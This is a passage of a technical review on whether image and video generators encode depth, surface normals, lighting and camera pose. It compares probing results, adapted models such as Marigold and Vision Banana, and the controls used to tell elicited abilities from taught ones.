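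| Test | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DINOv2 (base size) | CLIP (base size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in rooms: pixels within a factor of 1.25 | 83% | 93% | 52% |
| Depth on objects: pixels within a factor of 1.25 | 52% | 69% | 25% |
| Normals in rooms: pixels within 11.25° | 58% | 62% | 29% |
| Normals on objects: pixels within 11.25° | 40% | 48% | 17% |
| Matching in rooms, views less than 15° apart | 66% | 47% | 11% |
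| Matching in rooms, views more than 60° apart | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Matching on objects, views less than 30° apart | 91% | 91% | 42% |
| Matching on objects, views 90° to 120° apart | 11% | 32% | 11% |

Stable Diffusion did well on depth and normals, somewhat behind DINOv2. CLIP's results depend heavily on the question asked. A larger model of the CLIP type scored 99.2 when Zhan and colleagues asked which of two regions was farther away, but here CLIP got the depth right for barely half of the pixels in a room. Its depth maps seem to rely on patterns common in photographs, such as the floor being close to the camera. Its normals look blurry but plausible in rooms and clearly wrong on single objects, which appear in many poses and so offer fewer such patterns.

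MiDaS was trained entirely on depth, but it scored only 79 per cent on indoor scenes, below Stable Diffusion. A model that estimates depth well can still score modestly because these scores measure how well its features suit this probe.

The matching results are less favourable to the generator. In rooms, Stable Diffusion matched points far better than DINOv2 when the camera had hardly moved, but the advantage was gone beyond 60 degrees. On objects, its matching score fell from 91 per cent to 11 as the change in viewpoint grew. In photographs of chairs taken from very different angles, its features matched one leg to another or one corner of the seat to another, but rarely a leg to a corner. The features seem to encode both what a part is and where it appears in the picture. El Banani and colleagues suspect a link with the "Janus problem", in which systems that build three-dimensional objects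 using an image generator give an animal several faces.

El Banani and colleagues conclude that the models learn representations that are "view-consistent, not 3D consistent". That is a fair summary of the matching results, but a model could represent depth well and still do poorly on the matching test. Depth changes when the camera moves, so if features encode the depth and orientation of a surface relative to the camera, the features of one point should differ between views. The researchers allow for this possibility and compare it with theories of human vision in which the mind stores a series of linked views. Still, DINOv2 was better than Stable Diffusion both at depth and at matching objects across wide angles, so the two abilities are at least partly compatible.

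### Encoders that generate nothing

DINOv2 is trained to produce matching features for different crops of the same photograph, not to generate images. Yet it roughly equals Stable Diffusion on Zhan and colleagues' seven questions and beats it at depth and surface normals in El Banani and colleagues' tests. A model can therefore learn features that carry scene geometry without learning to generate images. A high probe score on Stable Diffusion also does not show that generation in particular taught it geometry, since good features for photographs may carry depth whatever task produced them.

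Learning to generate images doesn't guarantee such features either. VQGAN, an image generator, came last on all seven questions. The masked autoencoder MAE learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, which resembles a generator's task, but only 68 per cent of its indoor depth predictions were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

The models also differ in their training data, so it is hard to attribute their results to the training task alone. VQGAN and MAE learned from ImageNet, which is much smaller than the data sets used for Stable Diffusion and DINOv2. But CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of images and did worse than DINOv1, which learned only from ImageNet, so the amount of data alone doesn't determine performance. El Banani and colleagues found that the training task mattered more than the data set, though they compared published models and could not vary one factor at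 a time. DINOv2 may also have had an advantage on rooms, because its developers used NYUv2, the source of the test's room photographs, to help choose its training images. It also did best on single objects, so this can't fully explain its lead.

Generators and encoders differ in which layers depth is easiest to read from. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) used linear regression on 100 photographs of rooms and found that depth becomes steadily more predictable towards the last layers of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. In Stable Diffusion, depth is easiest to read from the middle layers, perhaps because the last layers have to turn the network's internal representation back into a prediction of noise.

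Depth should also need more processing than simpler properties. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) distinguishes boundaries, which depend on the contrast between neighbouring patches, from depth, which requires perspective, occlusion and relative size from across the image. At the third layer of a vision transformer, a linear probe for boundaries had an average precision of 0.82 with trained weights and 0.60 with random ones. Random mixing of nearby patches evidently helps a lot in finding edges, so an untrained baseline is especially important in studies that report object outlines.

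### Diffusion transformers

The findings about depth and early layout also hold for newer generators that use diffusion transformers. The evidence on support, shadows and occlusion still comes mostly from Stable Diffusion's U-Net, because the newer studies described here do not test for them.

*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) plotted the main components of the activations in Stable Diffusion 2, a U-Net, and in the medium and large versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which are transformers. In both designs, the outlines of the main objects, such as a bicycle and its parts, were stable by about 20 to 30 per cent of the way from noise to image. The plots were judged by eye rather than scored with a probe, but they agree with the results from clean-sample estimates.

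*MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026) is the most direct test for depth. They froze FLUX.1-dev, a transformer with 12 billion parameters, and trained decoders with about 36 million parameters on its activations for noised photographs. On rooms from NYUv2, the average depth error was 12 per cent, and the predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 95 per cent of pixels. DINOv3 had an average error of 13 per cent, even though its weights were not frozen, and the best frozen U-Net method in the comparison also had 13 per cent. The frozen FLUX features did worse than DINOv3 at dividing a picture into labelled objects.

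These scores show that the information is available, but they are weak evidence about its form, because the decoders are far larger than a linear probe. The network also received a caption for each photograph, and the method added the words "near" and "far" to find the parts of the image that respond to them.

Akarken and colleagues argue that the information is spread over the course of denoising, because their results depended heavily on combining four noise levels. The average depth error was 43 per cent with nearly clean latents alone and 12 per cent with all four levels. However, the comparison doesn't include any of the noisier levels alone. Zhan and colleagues found that the best level for depth in Stable Diffusion was slightly noisy, so a better choice of single level might have narrowed the gap. The four-level version also uses a small transformer to combine the levels, which may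 account for some of the improvement.

Finding the best layer takes more searching in a diffusion transformer than in a U-Net. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found that layer 9 best separated an image into objects in both Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, while in FLUX layers 12 and 17 did. Transformers can also contain a few activations far larger than the rest, which dominate any comparison of features. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) adjusts these activations before matching points between images, and Akarken and colleagues normalise each layer for the same reason. A poor score on raw transformer features may therefore be due to their scale.

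*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) provides the best-controlled comparison of how old and new generators represent the direction from which the camera views a scene. Ding rendered 48 scenes with a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moves around the spheres, the renderer adjusts the camera's aim and zoom to keep their centres at the same two pixels. Their position in the image therefore gives no information about the viewing direction, and a probe has to rely on apparent size, shading, shadows and the floor. Ding averaged the activations in a small square inside each sphere and fitted a linear probe for the viewing direction.

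A probe could still succeed by learning what a few measurements look like from familiar camera positions. To test for this, Ding also trained a small neural network on the measured sizes, outlines and shadows of the spheres, and scored every method at new camera positions inside and outside the range used for fitting. The table gives the average error in degrees. Random guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees.

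| Source of the prediction | Inside the range | Outside the range | Same model's input, inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α (diffusion transformer) | 4.5 | 6.5 | 30.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (diffusion transformer) | 6.5 | 22.3 | 40.1 |
| DiT-XL/2 (diffusion transformer) | 4.4 | 8.3 | 20.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (U-Net) | 2.1 | 7.7 | 28.6 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 20.0 |
| MAE | 2.1 | 6.2 | 10.7 |
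| CLIP | 2.6 | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| SigLIP (image and text encoder) | 3.0 | 7.5 | 19.3 |
| Measured sizes, outlines and shadows | 2.4 | 63.4 | n/a |

Inside the range, the measurements did as well as any model, so a high score there would have shown little. Outside it, the measurements failed, while the probes on seven of the eight models stayed within about 8 degrees. The features therefore contain something more general than a record of those measurements. The models may well have seen similar viewpoints during their own training, so the test measures how the features are organised rather than whether a model can represent a view it has never seen.

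The generators again had no advantage over the encoders. Even CLIP and MAE, which were poor at depth, did just as well here, and the newest generator, Stable Diffusion 3, was the least accurate of the eight.

Features that encode the viewing direction have to change when the camera moves, which may partly explain why Stable Diffusion fails to match points between views from widely different angles. DINOv2 encodes the direction just as well but fails less often, so there must be other reasons too.

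The clean result for spheres weakened as the scenes became more realistic. With cylinders, or with cubes lined up with the pair, the probes on PixArt-α and DINOv2 no longer worked outside the range. When shapes, colours, floors and lighting all varied together, the diffusion transformers lost accuracy even inside the range, but DINOv2 did not. With scanned household objects under realistic lighting, the diffusion transformers' errors outside the range were above 90 degrees, which is worse than guessing. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and MAE did best in these scenes.

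Part of the problem may be that the probe had only 33 scenes from which to learn to separate direction from appearance. When Ding fitted a separate probe to each pair of scanned objects, these probes recovered the direction to within a few degrees inside the range. The direction can therefore still be read for real objects, but each pair needs its own probe, and these probes also fail outside the range.

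## Adapting generators to output depth, surface normals and lighting

Researchers can get a generator to output a scene property as an image, instead of fitting a probe to its activations. A depth map is a picture in which brightness or colour stands for distance, and a normal map uses the red, green and blue channels for the three components of a surface's direction. An image generator can output either one the same way it outputs a photograph. Some methods change only the prompt, while others add a fixed vector to the model's internal representation, add a few weights or retrain most of the network.

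A good result has two possible explanations. The adaptation may have *elicited* the property, if the network already computed it and only had to output it in the right format. Or it may have *taught* the property, if the network learned from the labels how to compute it, starting from features that had developed for other purposes. Eliciting is more plausible when the adaptation changes little and uses few labels, but neither condition proves it.

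### Prompting without retraining

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer and colleagues used prompts alone to make Google's video generator Veo 3 perform vision tasks. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) notes that generators prompted this way can produce pictures that look like depth maps, normal maps and object masks. The results are below the state of the art on modern benchmarks, partly because the generators don't follow the requested format closely enough for a program to turn the colours back into numbers.

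*ReVision* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested FLUX.2 klein, a generator with 9 billion parameters, before and after adaptation. Before adaptation, its depth predictions had an average error of 55 per cent, and its surface normals were off by an average of 106 degrees, compared with 90 for random directions. After adaptation, the errors were 5 per cent and 18 degrees.

The score for normals probably understates what the unadapted generator can do. Yang and colleagues use a colour code in which a wall facing the camera contains no blue. In the code that Gabeur and colleagues use, the same wall is light blue, and the red and green channels are also reversed. A perfect map in one code would count as almost 180 degrees wrong in the other, so a low score after prompting is weak evidence that the property is missing.

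In *Generative Models: What Do They Know?*, Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023) instructed InstructPix2Pix, an older image-editing model, to turn a photograph into a surface normal map. It returned the photograph almost unchanged.

### Painting a chrome ball

Prompting is easier when the requested picture is a familiar kind. *DiffusionLight* (2023) recovers a scene's lighting by having Stable Diffusion XL paint a chrome ball into the photograph. A mirrored ball reflects light from nearly every direction, including light from lamps and windows outside the frame. A program can unwrap the reflection into a map of how much light arrives from each direction.

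The generator receives the photograph, a prompt for "a perfect mirrored reflective chrome ball" and a depth map from a separate network. ControlNet, an add-on for diffusion models, makes the picture follow the depth map. The result depends heavily on the random starting noise, and some noise patterns produced a disco ball whatever the photograph showed. The method therefore generates several balls, averages them and uses the average to find better starting noise.

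In an ordinary image, a lamp and a sheet of paper can both be pure white, although the lamp is far brighter. To recover the difference, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights on synthetic chrome balls at different exposures. The generator can then paint darker versions of the same ball, in which only the strongest lights remain white, and a program merges the versions. *DiffusionLight-Turbo* (2025) speeds up the method with another small set of weights, trained to predict the median of the original method's results. It uses these weights for the first fifth of the denoising and the exposure weights for the rest.

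The generator's estimate of the light's direction is closer to elicited than taught, because it paints the ball without training on photographs paired with their true lighting. The range of brightness comes partly from the synthetic balls. Most of what the ball reflects is outside the photograph, so the generator has to invent it. A convincing reflection of a window is evidence about the scene's lighting only if the window is on the side the light actually comes from.

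### Fixed offsets in StyleGAN

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, which produces an image in one pass instead of by gradual denoising. One part of it turns random numbers into a code $w$, and another part, $G$, turns the code into an image. Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, looked for an offset $d_c$ for each property $c$ such that

$$G(w + d_c) \approx P_c(G(w))$$

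Here $P_c$ is an existing network that estimates the property from an image, such as ZoeDepth for depth or Omnidata-v2 for normals. The search minimises the average absolute difference between the two sides over about 2,000 generated bedroom images, though about 200 are often enough. It takes less than two minutes on one GPU and does not change StyleGAN's weights. The same offset works for every image the model generates.

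Of the methods described here, this gives the best evidence that adaptation elicits information the generator already has. The offset is the same for every bedroom, so it contains no information about any particular one. The differences between depth maps must come from the code $w$ and StyleGAN's original weights.

Since generated bedrooms have no measured depth, Bhattad and colleagues judged accuracy by agreement with the estimators. StyleGAN's depth maps differed from ZoeDepth's by 0.102 on average, while those of four other depth networks differed by 0.124 to 0.139. But the search had fitted StyleGAN's offset to ZoeDepth, and the other networks had no such fitting, so this doesn't show that StyleGAN is more accurate. For normals, StyleGAN differed from Omnidata-v2 by 0.083, compared with about 0.05 for three other networks, even though its offset had been fitted to Omnidata-v2.

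Two other results are harder to explain as imitation of the estimators. Bhattad and colleagues searched for albedo and shading separately, but the product of StyleGAN's two maps matched the image more closely than the product of the maps from the estimator that guided the search. They also relit 214 scenes in 16 ways, using further offsets from an earlier method, StyLitGAN. Surface normals shouldn't change with the light, but the estimators' normals shifted by about 8 degrees on average, while StyleGAN's shifted much less.

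The relighting result shows that lighting and surface direction are largely separate in StyleGAN's latent code. It does not show that StyleGAN's normals would be equally stable on real photographs, because StyleGAN produced both the lighting changes and the normals. The offsets do not yet work reliably on real photographs. Using them requires first finding the latent code that reproduces a given photograph, and existing methods for this disturb the arrangement of codes on which the offsets depend.

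### Small low-rank updates

Researchers have not found a similarly well-organised code in diffusion models. Du and colleagues therefore used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices. For an input $a$, the layer's output becomes

$$o = W a + W_u W_l\, a$$

If $W$ has $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, $W_u$ is $d_1 \times r$ and $W_l$ is $r \times d_2$, where the rank $r$ is small. For a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix, a rank-8 update has 20,480 numbers instead of 1.6 million. Either $W_u$ or $W_l$ starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as before. A low rank limits the number of directions in which the update can change a layer's output, but not the size of the change.

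Du and colleagues added rank-8 updates to the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which came to 1.59 million new weights, or 0.17 per cent of the model. They trained separate updates for normals, depth, albedo and shading. The network receives a photograph and the name of the property, and outputs the map in a single pass through the same VAE decoder that produces its ordinary images. The training labels again came from existing estimators.

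On DIODE, a set of photographs with measured geometry, the adapted generator had an average error of 20.3 degrees for normals after training on 4,000 images, compared with 18.9 for Omnidata-v2, which had supplied the training labels. Its median error was slightly lower, at 12.5 degrees against 13.4, so it was better on a typical pixel but made more large mistakes.

The number of labels made a considerable difference. The table gives the average error for normals in degrees.

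| Method | 250 labels | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 29.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Low-rank update | 27.7 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Retraining all the weights | 34.4 | 25.2 | 28.0 | 27.4 |

Du and colleagues emphasise that 250 labels are enough for credible maps, but with that many the low-rank update is only 1.4 degrees better than the linear probe. Most of its advantage appears with more labels, which hardly improve the probe. The table is consistent with two explanations. Du and colleagues favour the first, that the information is spread through the network, so a probe on any single layer misses much of it. The second is that the update learns part of the computation from the extra labels.

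Better image generators also gave better maps. Among three models trained on faces, the average error fell as image quality rose, from 20.0 degrees for VQGAN to 16.9 for StyleGAN2 and 15.3 for StyleGAN-XL. Later versions of Stable Diffusion did better than earlier ones. This is consistent with the idea that learning to generate good images involves learning scene properties. But the three face models also differ in design and in the size of the update, and a generator with better general-purpose features should give better maps even if it had never computed surface normals.

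### Fine-tuning on synthetic depth

Ke, Obukhov and colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation*, retrained a much larger part of the model. Their depth estimator, Marigold, starts from Stable Diffusion 2 and keeps the VAE frozen. Depth maps go through the VAE as grey images, and it reconstructs them with negligible error although its developers built it for colour pictures. Before encoding, each depth map $d$ is rescaled to

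$$\tilde d = 2\left(\frac{d - d_2}{d_{98} - d_2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $d_2$ and $d_{98}$ are the distances below which 2 and 98 per cent of its pixels fall. Most values then lie between −1 and 1, so Marigold predicts relative depth, not metres.

During training, the U-Net learns to remove noise added to the latent of the depth map, given the clean latent of the photograph. The only structural change is a wider first layer to accept both latents, but training updates all the U-Net's weights. Ke and colleagues used 74,000 synthetic images, about 54,000 of rooms and 20,000 of streets, because renderers provide exact depth for every pixel. Training took two and a half days on one consumer GPU.

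The successor, *Marigold V2* (Pavlovic, Wandel and colleagues, 2026), uses the same two synthetic data sets but starts from Qwen-Image-Edit, a large diffusion transformer for editing images. The table compares both models with others that do not start from a generator. Errors are averages in per cent, computed after fitting each prediction's scale and shift to the true depth.

| Model | Starts from a generator | Images with depth labels | NYUv2 (rooms) | KITTI (streets) | ETH3D (mixed) |
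|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDaS | no | 2 million | 11.1 | 23.6 | 18.4 |
| Depth Anything V2 | no | 62.6 million | 4.5 | 7.4 | 13.1 |
| Depth Anything V2, small training set | no | 54,000 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 12.3 |
| MoGe-2 | no | 8.9 million | 3.1 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| π³ | no | over 9 million | 2.9 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Marigold | yes | 74,000 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| Marigold V2 | yes | 74,000 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 2.8 |

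Marigold V2 roughly matches the best specialist model with less than a hundredth as many labelled images as it used. The reduction is in labels, not in training as a whole, because the generators had already learned from enormous collections of images.

Marigold originally generated its depth maps in 50 denoising steps and averaged ten runs. In Ke and colleagues' tests, accuracy improved with more steps and levelled off at around ten, which suggested that gradual denoising helped. In *Fine-Tuning Image-Conditional Diffusion Models is Easier than You Think* (2024), Martin Garcia and colleagues found that a flaw in the sampler had caused the poor results with few steps. In a one-step run, the network received pure noise along with a signal that its input was nearly clean. With the flaw corrected, one step was enough, and they could train the network directly on the error in its finished map.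 In Pavlovic and colleagues' comparison, the one-step model's normals were off by 16.5 degrees on NYUv2, compared with 16.4 for DSINE, a specialist model trained on twice as many images.

Marigold V2 removes the noise altogether. The network $f$ receives the latent of the photograph, $z_I$, always with the same noise-level setting, and its output gives the depth latent by subtraction:

$$\hat z_d = z_I - f(z_I)$$

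Pavlovic and colleagues trained rank-128 updates on a compressed copy of Qwen-Image-Edit, which took about a week on a single GPU. The procedure is ordinary supervised training of an image-to-image network that starts from a generator's weights, and it involves no sampling from a range of possible pictures. This makes the "good starting point" explanation more plausible than it was for StyleGAN.

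The choice of generator still matters. Pavlovic and colleagues applied the same recipe to three generators, and the average depth error was 7.1 per cent with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 4.8 per cent with FLUX.2 klein and 4.1 per cent with Qwen-Image-Edit. The newer generators evidently provide something useful for depth that the labels do not, although they are also much larger.

The recipe also works for albedo, the colour of a surface independent of lighting. *Marigold* (2025), a longer account of the original method, extends it from depth to other kinds of image analysis, including separating albedo from lighting. On synthetic rooms, Marigold V2's albedo maps scored 20.8 decibels on a standard measure of similarity to the true map, compared with 18.2 for the earlier Marigold and 19.3 for the best other method in the comparison. Marigold V2 had trained on other images from the same collection,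 so this test is easier than the ones for depth.

### Instruction-tuned generators

Most of these methods produce a separate model, or at least a separate set of weights, for each property. Gabeur and colleagues instead trained a single model, Vision Banana, that performs several vision tasks and can still generate images. They continued training Google's Nano Banana Pro on its original data, mixed with a very small share of vision-task data. All the depth and normal examples came from renderers.

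A written instruction specifies the task and the colours. For depth, the model has to output metres, so the colour code needs to cover any distance. Gabeur and colleagues first compress a distance of $d$ metres to a number between 0 and 1, which with their settings is

$$f(d) = 1 - \frac{1}{(1 + d/10)^2}$$

They then use this number as a position on a path along the edges of the colour cube, from black to white. One metre is 17 per cent of the way along the path, 10 metres is 75 per cent and 100 metres is 99 per cent. Nearby distances therefore get most of the colours, and a program can convert any colour back into metres.

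The table gives the percentage of pixels whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Unlike in the previous table, the predictions were not corrected for scale.

| Test photographs | Vision Banana | Depth Anything 3 | UniK3D | MoGe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 (rooms) | 94.8 | 96.3 | 96.5 | 96.1 |
| ETH3D (mixed) | 93.5 | 91.7 | 68.7 | 90.8 |
| DIODE (rooms) | 91.7 | 83.8 | 71.3 | 66.4 |
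| KITTI (streets) | 91.5 | 95.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 |
| nuScenes (streets) | 64.3 | n/a | 84.0 | 82.0 |

Gabeur and colleagues report that Vision Banana beats Depth Anything 3 on average, 92.9 per cent to 91.8, across the four datasets both were tested on. Vision Banana wins on two of the four, and most of its average lead comes from DIODE. It is far behind on nuScenes. However, the specialist models in the table all used information about the camera's lens during training, and Vision Banana did not.

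Vision Banana is competitive with specialist models on surface normals but not clearly ahead of them. Its average error on three indoor datasets was 15.5 degrees, compared with 16.6 for Lotus-2, another model adapted from a generator. That comparison leaves out MoGe-2, which had errors of 14.7 degrees on NYUv2 and 12.8 on ScanNet in Pavlovic and colleagues' results. Vision Banana's errors on those two datasets were 17.8 and 15.1 degrees.

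People preferred Vision Banana's pictures to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5 per cent of the time for images made from text and 47.8 per cent of the time for edited images. Gabeur and colleagues conclude that the representations were already present and "only needed to be unlocked". The preserved image quality shows that the model can estimate depth without giving up image generation. But a large network can learn a new task and keep its old ones, so this doesn't show that the model could already estimate depth. Labelled images can also be numerous even when they make up a very small share of a very large training run.

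Yang and colleagues keep the weights of the generator, FLUX.2 klein, frozen and add temporary updates for each request. Qwen3.5, a model that interprets images and text, processes the photograph and the instruction. A trained network then converts Qwen's activations into rank-16 updates for 112 places in FLUX.2 klein, which generates the map. The average depth error was 4.0 per cent on NYUv2 and 9.1 per cent on KITTI, compared with 5.7 and 22.7 per cent for an ordinary low-rank update that stayed the same for every photograph.

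Since Qwen also sees the photograph, it could work out the geometry and pass it to the generator through the updates. To test this, Yang and colleagues generated the updates from a different photograph, keeping the task the same. The depth error rose only from 4.9 to 6.2 per cent, and the error for normals from 18.0 to 18.8 degrees. With updates meant for a different task, the normals were off by 94 degrees. The updates therefore mostly specify the task, and the generator extracts nearly all the geometry itself.

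### Eliciting or teaching

The most common control is to adapt an untrained network in the same way. Du and colleagues trained their low-rank updates on a Stable Diffusion U-Net with random weights, and it failed to produce usable normals, so the updates cannot learn the task alone. But this doesn't show whether the pretrained network already represented depth or only had other features that helped the updates learn it, because an untrained network has neither and should fail in both cases.

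Good results from few labels are not specific to generators. Du and colleagues added low-rank updates and a linear output layer to DINOv2, which doesn't generate images. Its average error for surface normals was 19.7 degrees, slightly lower than Stable Diffusion's 20.3, and the depth results were also close. Depth Anything V2, which builds on DINOv2, used only 54,000 labelled images and did slightly better than the first Marigold on rooms and streets, though much worse on ETH3D. DINOv2's success can't come from a hidden ability to draw normal maps, but its features may still contain depth and surface direction, as linear probes for depth suggest.

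A third control is to try to produce an output that the model is unlikely to represent. Bhattad and colleagues searched for an offset that would make StyleGAN swap the left and right halves of its images, and found none that worked. This shows that an offset cannot produce every transformation. But the control is fairly easy to pass, because a swap moves everything, while depth and normal maps keep every object in place. A stricter version would use an arbitrary map that also keeps objects in place, such as one that gives each type of furniture a random brightness. Low-rank updates and full fine-tuning need this control more than StyleGAN offsets do, because they have far more freedom to learn an arbitrary task.

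Changing the training images gives another indication. If the labels only had to show the network which quantity to draw, almost any set of scenes should do. Ke and colleagues found a large difference:

| Training images | Error on rooms (NYUv2) | Error on streets (KITTI) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic streets only | 13.9% | 15.4% |
| Synthetic rooms only | 5.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 5.6% | 11.3% |

Training on streets alone left the error on rooms more than twice as high, which suggests that training taught the generator at least part of the task. But the streets came from only a few virtual scenes, and training on rooms gave better results even on real streets, so the variety and realism of the images may matter more than their subject. The good transfer from synthetic rooms to real streets is easier to explain if the generator already had much of what it needed before this training.

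Labels can also determine what counts as depth. Marigold V2 initially gave the distance to a pane of glass instead of to the objects behind it, because its training labels did. Pavlovic and colleagues trained it further on synthetic scenes labelled with the depth behind the glass, and its error on such scenes fell from 13.7 to 8.2 per cent. A generator has to account for both the glass and the objects behind it to draw a convincing window, so the network may already have had information about those objects, but the improvement does not show that it had computed their distance before the extra training.

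## Three-dimensional structure and camera motion in video generators

A depth map gives the distance from the camera to each point in a single picture. Reconstructing a room from a video requires accurate depth in every frame and an accurate estimate of how the camera moved between frames. Suppose a camera starts one metre in front of a mug and slides 30 centimetres to the right, so that the mug is now 1.04 metres away and off to the left. If a program estimates that the camera moved only 20 centimetres, it will place a second mug 10 centimetres from the first, even though both depth maps are perfect.

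A point at distance $d$ in frame $i$ has the position

$$X = c_i + d\,R_i\,r$$

in the coordinates of the first frame's camera. Here $r$ is the direction from the camera through the pixel, $R_i$ is how far the camera has turned since the first frame, and $c_i$ is where it is now. A *point map* gives $X$ for every pixel, and $R_i$ and $c_i$ together are the *camera pose*.

### Points and poses from frozen features

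Huang and colleagues tested whether a probe could recover point maps, depth and camera poses from frozen video models. They ran the generators on noised real videos with an empty prompt. Their probe, a four-block transformer, received the activations for the first frame and three others, at least five frames apart. Each block applies attention within each frame and then across all four, and separate output heads produce the point maps, depth and poses.

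The videos were 11,000 clips from CO3Dv2, in which the camera circles an object, and 6,000 clips of larger, cluttered scenes from DL3DV. The researchers kept a tenth of each set for testing. A video alone does not reveal a scene's absolute size, so they rescaled each scene before measuring errors. They also aligned the predicted points with the labels. For camera pose they used AUC@30, which counts a pose as right only if both the rotation and the direction of movement are close enough.

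The table gives their main results. The point errors are multiplied by ten, as in the paper.

| Source of the features | Objects: points | Objects: depth | Objects: pose (AUC@30) | Scenes: points | Scenes: depth | Scenes: pose (AUC@30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one frame at a time | 0.559 | 0.209 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA (video encoder) | 0.439 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
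| CogVideoX (generator) | 0.485 | 0.231 | 0.569 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Aether (CogVideoX with 3D training) | 0.501 | 0.249 | 0.571 | 1.566 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 (generator) | 0.391 | 0.196 | 0.643 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| Wan 2.1, 14B (generator) | 0.284 | 0.151 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R (trained to predict points) | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

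Fast3R is the upper reference because its developers trained it to predict point maps from several images. Wan 2.1 scores slightly below it on objects and above it on scenes. Fast3R's training data included the object dataset CO3D but not the scene dataset DL3DV, which probably explains part of the reversal. Wan's training data are undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether they included similar clips. Wan is also about 22 times as large as Fast3R. The comparison uses the same small probe on both models' features and doesn't evaluate Fast3R's own reconstructions.

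Even so, a model with no known training on three-dimensional labels did about as well as one built for the task. But a model doesn't have to generate video to do well. V-JEPA, a video encoder that generates nothing and has about a ninth as many parameters as CogVideoX, beat it on points and poses in both collections.

### What the probe may work out for itself

DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so its features serve as the control for how well the probe can relate the frames by itself. Huang and colleagues added a marker for the first frame to indicate which coordinates the probe should use.

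DINOv2 did well at depth, which needs only one frame, and badly at every task that requires linking frames. On scenes, its point error was more than twice Wan's. On objects, its pose score was still 0.508, so much of the score on circling videos doesn't require a video model. Huang and colleagues also tried the newer DINOv3 on a smaller set of scenes, and the pose score rose only from 0.131 to 0.151. Giving the probe sixteen frames instead of four raised DINOv2's score to 0.149.

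However, VGGT, the network that made the labels, shows that per-frame features can be enough. According to *Diversity-aware View Partitioning for Scalable VGGT* (2026), it computes DINOv2 tokens for each image, passes them through 24 layers of alternating attention, and gives its outputs in the coordinates of the first view. It is therefore a much deeper version of the DINOv2 control, and it is accurate enough to supply the labels.

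The control seems to be limited more by its training data than by its network depth. When Huang and colleagues trained the VGGT architecture from scratch on their own clips, its point error on scenes was 2.751, hardly better than the small probe's 2.814. Replacing DINO's features with frozen Wan features reduced the error to 1.034, and this version usually beat the original while using less than a tenth of the training data. A few thousand videos are therefore enough to learn to read multi-view geometry from Wan's features, but too few to learn it from separate frames. This implies that Wan must already have done most of the work of relating the frames.

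Wan may not represent three-dimensional structure. It might only track how patches of the image move from frame to frame, with the probe doing the triangulation. The DINOv2 control cannot rule this out because DINOv2 has no information about motion. A better control would give the probe tracked points or optical flow (how far each pixel moves between frames) without any depth. The study also did not probe an untrained generator or the VAE's latent, which already merges neighbouring frames in models such as Wan.

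*Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar probe on scenes and varied its depth from one block to six. Wan's point error was 0.126 with one block and 0.119 with four (these errors are not multiplied by ten), so the probe does not need a long computation to reach similar accuracy. However, one block can still compare frames, and the output heads add some computation.

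### Labels from VGGT and labels from COLMAP

Labels from VGGT may skew the comparison, especially because the probe is a shallow copy of VGGT. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on about 1,000 of the scenes with labels from COLMAP, a classical program that matches points between images and solves for the geometry. COLMAP uses no learned model, but it gives positions for only 1 to 2 per cent of pixels, so the pose scores are the most useful.

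| Source of the features | Pose on scenes, VGGT labels (full set) | Pose on scenes, COLMAP labels (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, 14B | 0.660 | 0.553 |
| Fast3R | 0.637 | 0.549 |
| V-JEPA | 0.558 | 0.526 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.607 | 0.509 |
| Aether | 0.527 | 0.426 |
| CogVideoX | 0.486 | 0.413 |
| DINOv2 | 0.245 | 0.124 |

The ranking, which Huang and colleagues call "remarkably consistent", holds at the top and bottom, but V-JEPA overtakes Open-Sora 2.0 and comes within 0.03 of Wan. The smaller training set may partly explain this. The gap between video models and separate frames remains after the change of labels, but the advantage of generators over a video encoder looks less certain, at least for camera pose. For dense point maps, the evidence still depends on VGGT.

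### Layers, noise and model size

Huang and colleagues compared three layers at four noise levels in each generator, and middle layers with a little noise always worked best. The researchers suggest that early layers have not yet formed the relevant features and that late layers specialise in producing the output. With almost no noise, denoising is too easy to require much understanding of the scene, and with heavy noise, too little of the video remains. Depth was also easiest to read from Stable Diffusion when the photographs were slightly noisy.

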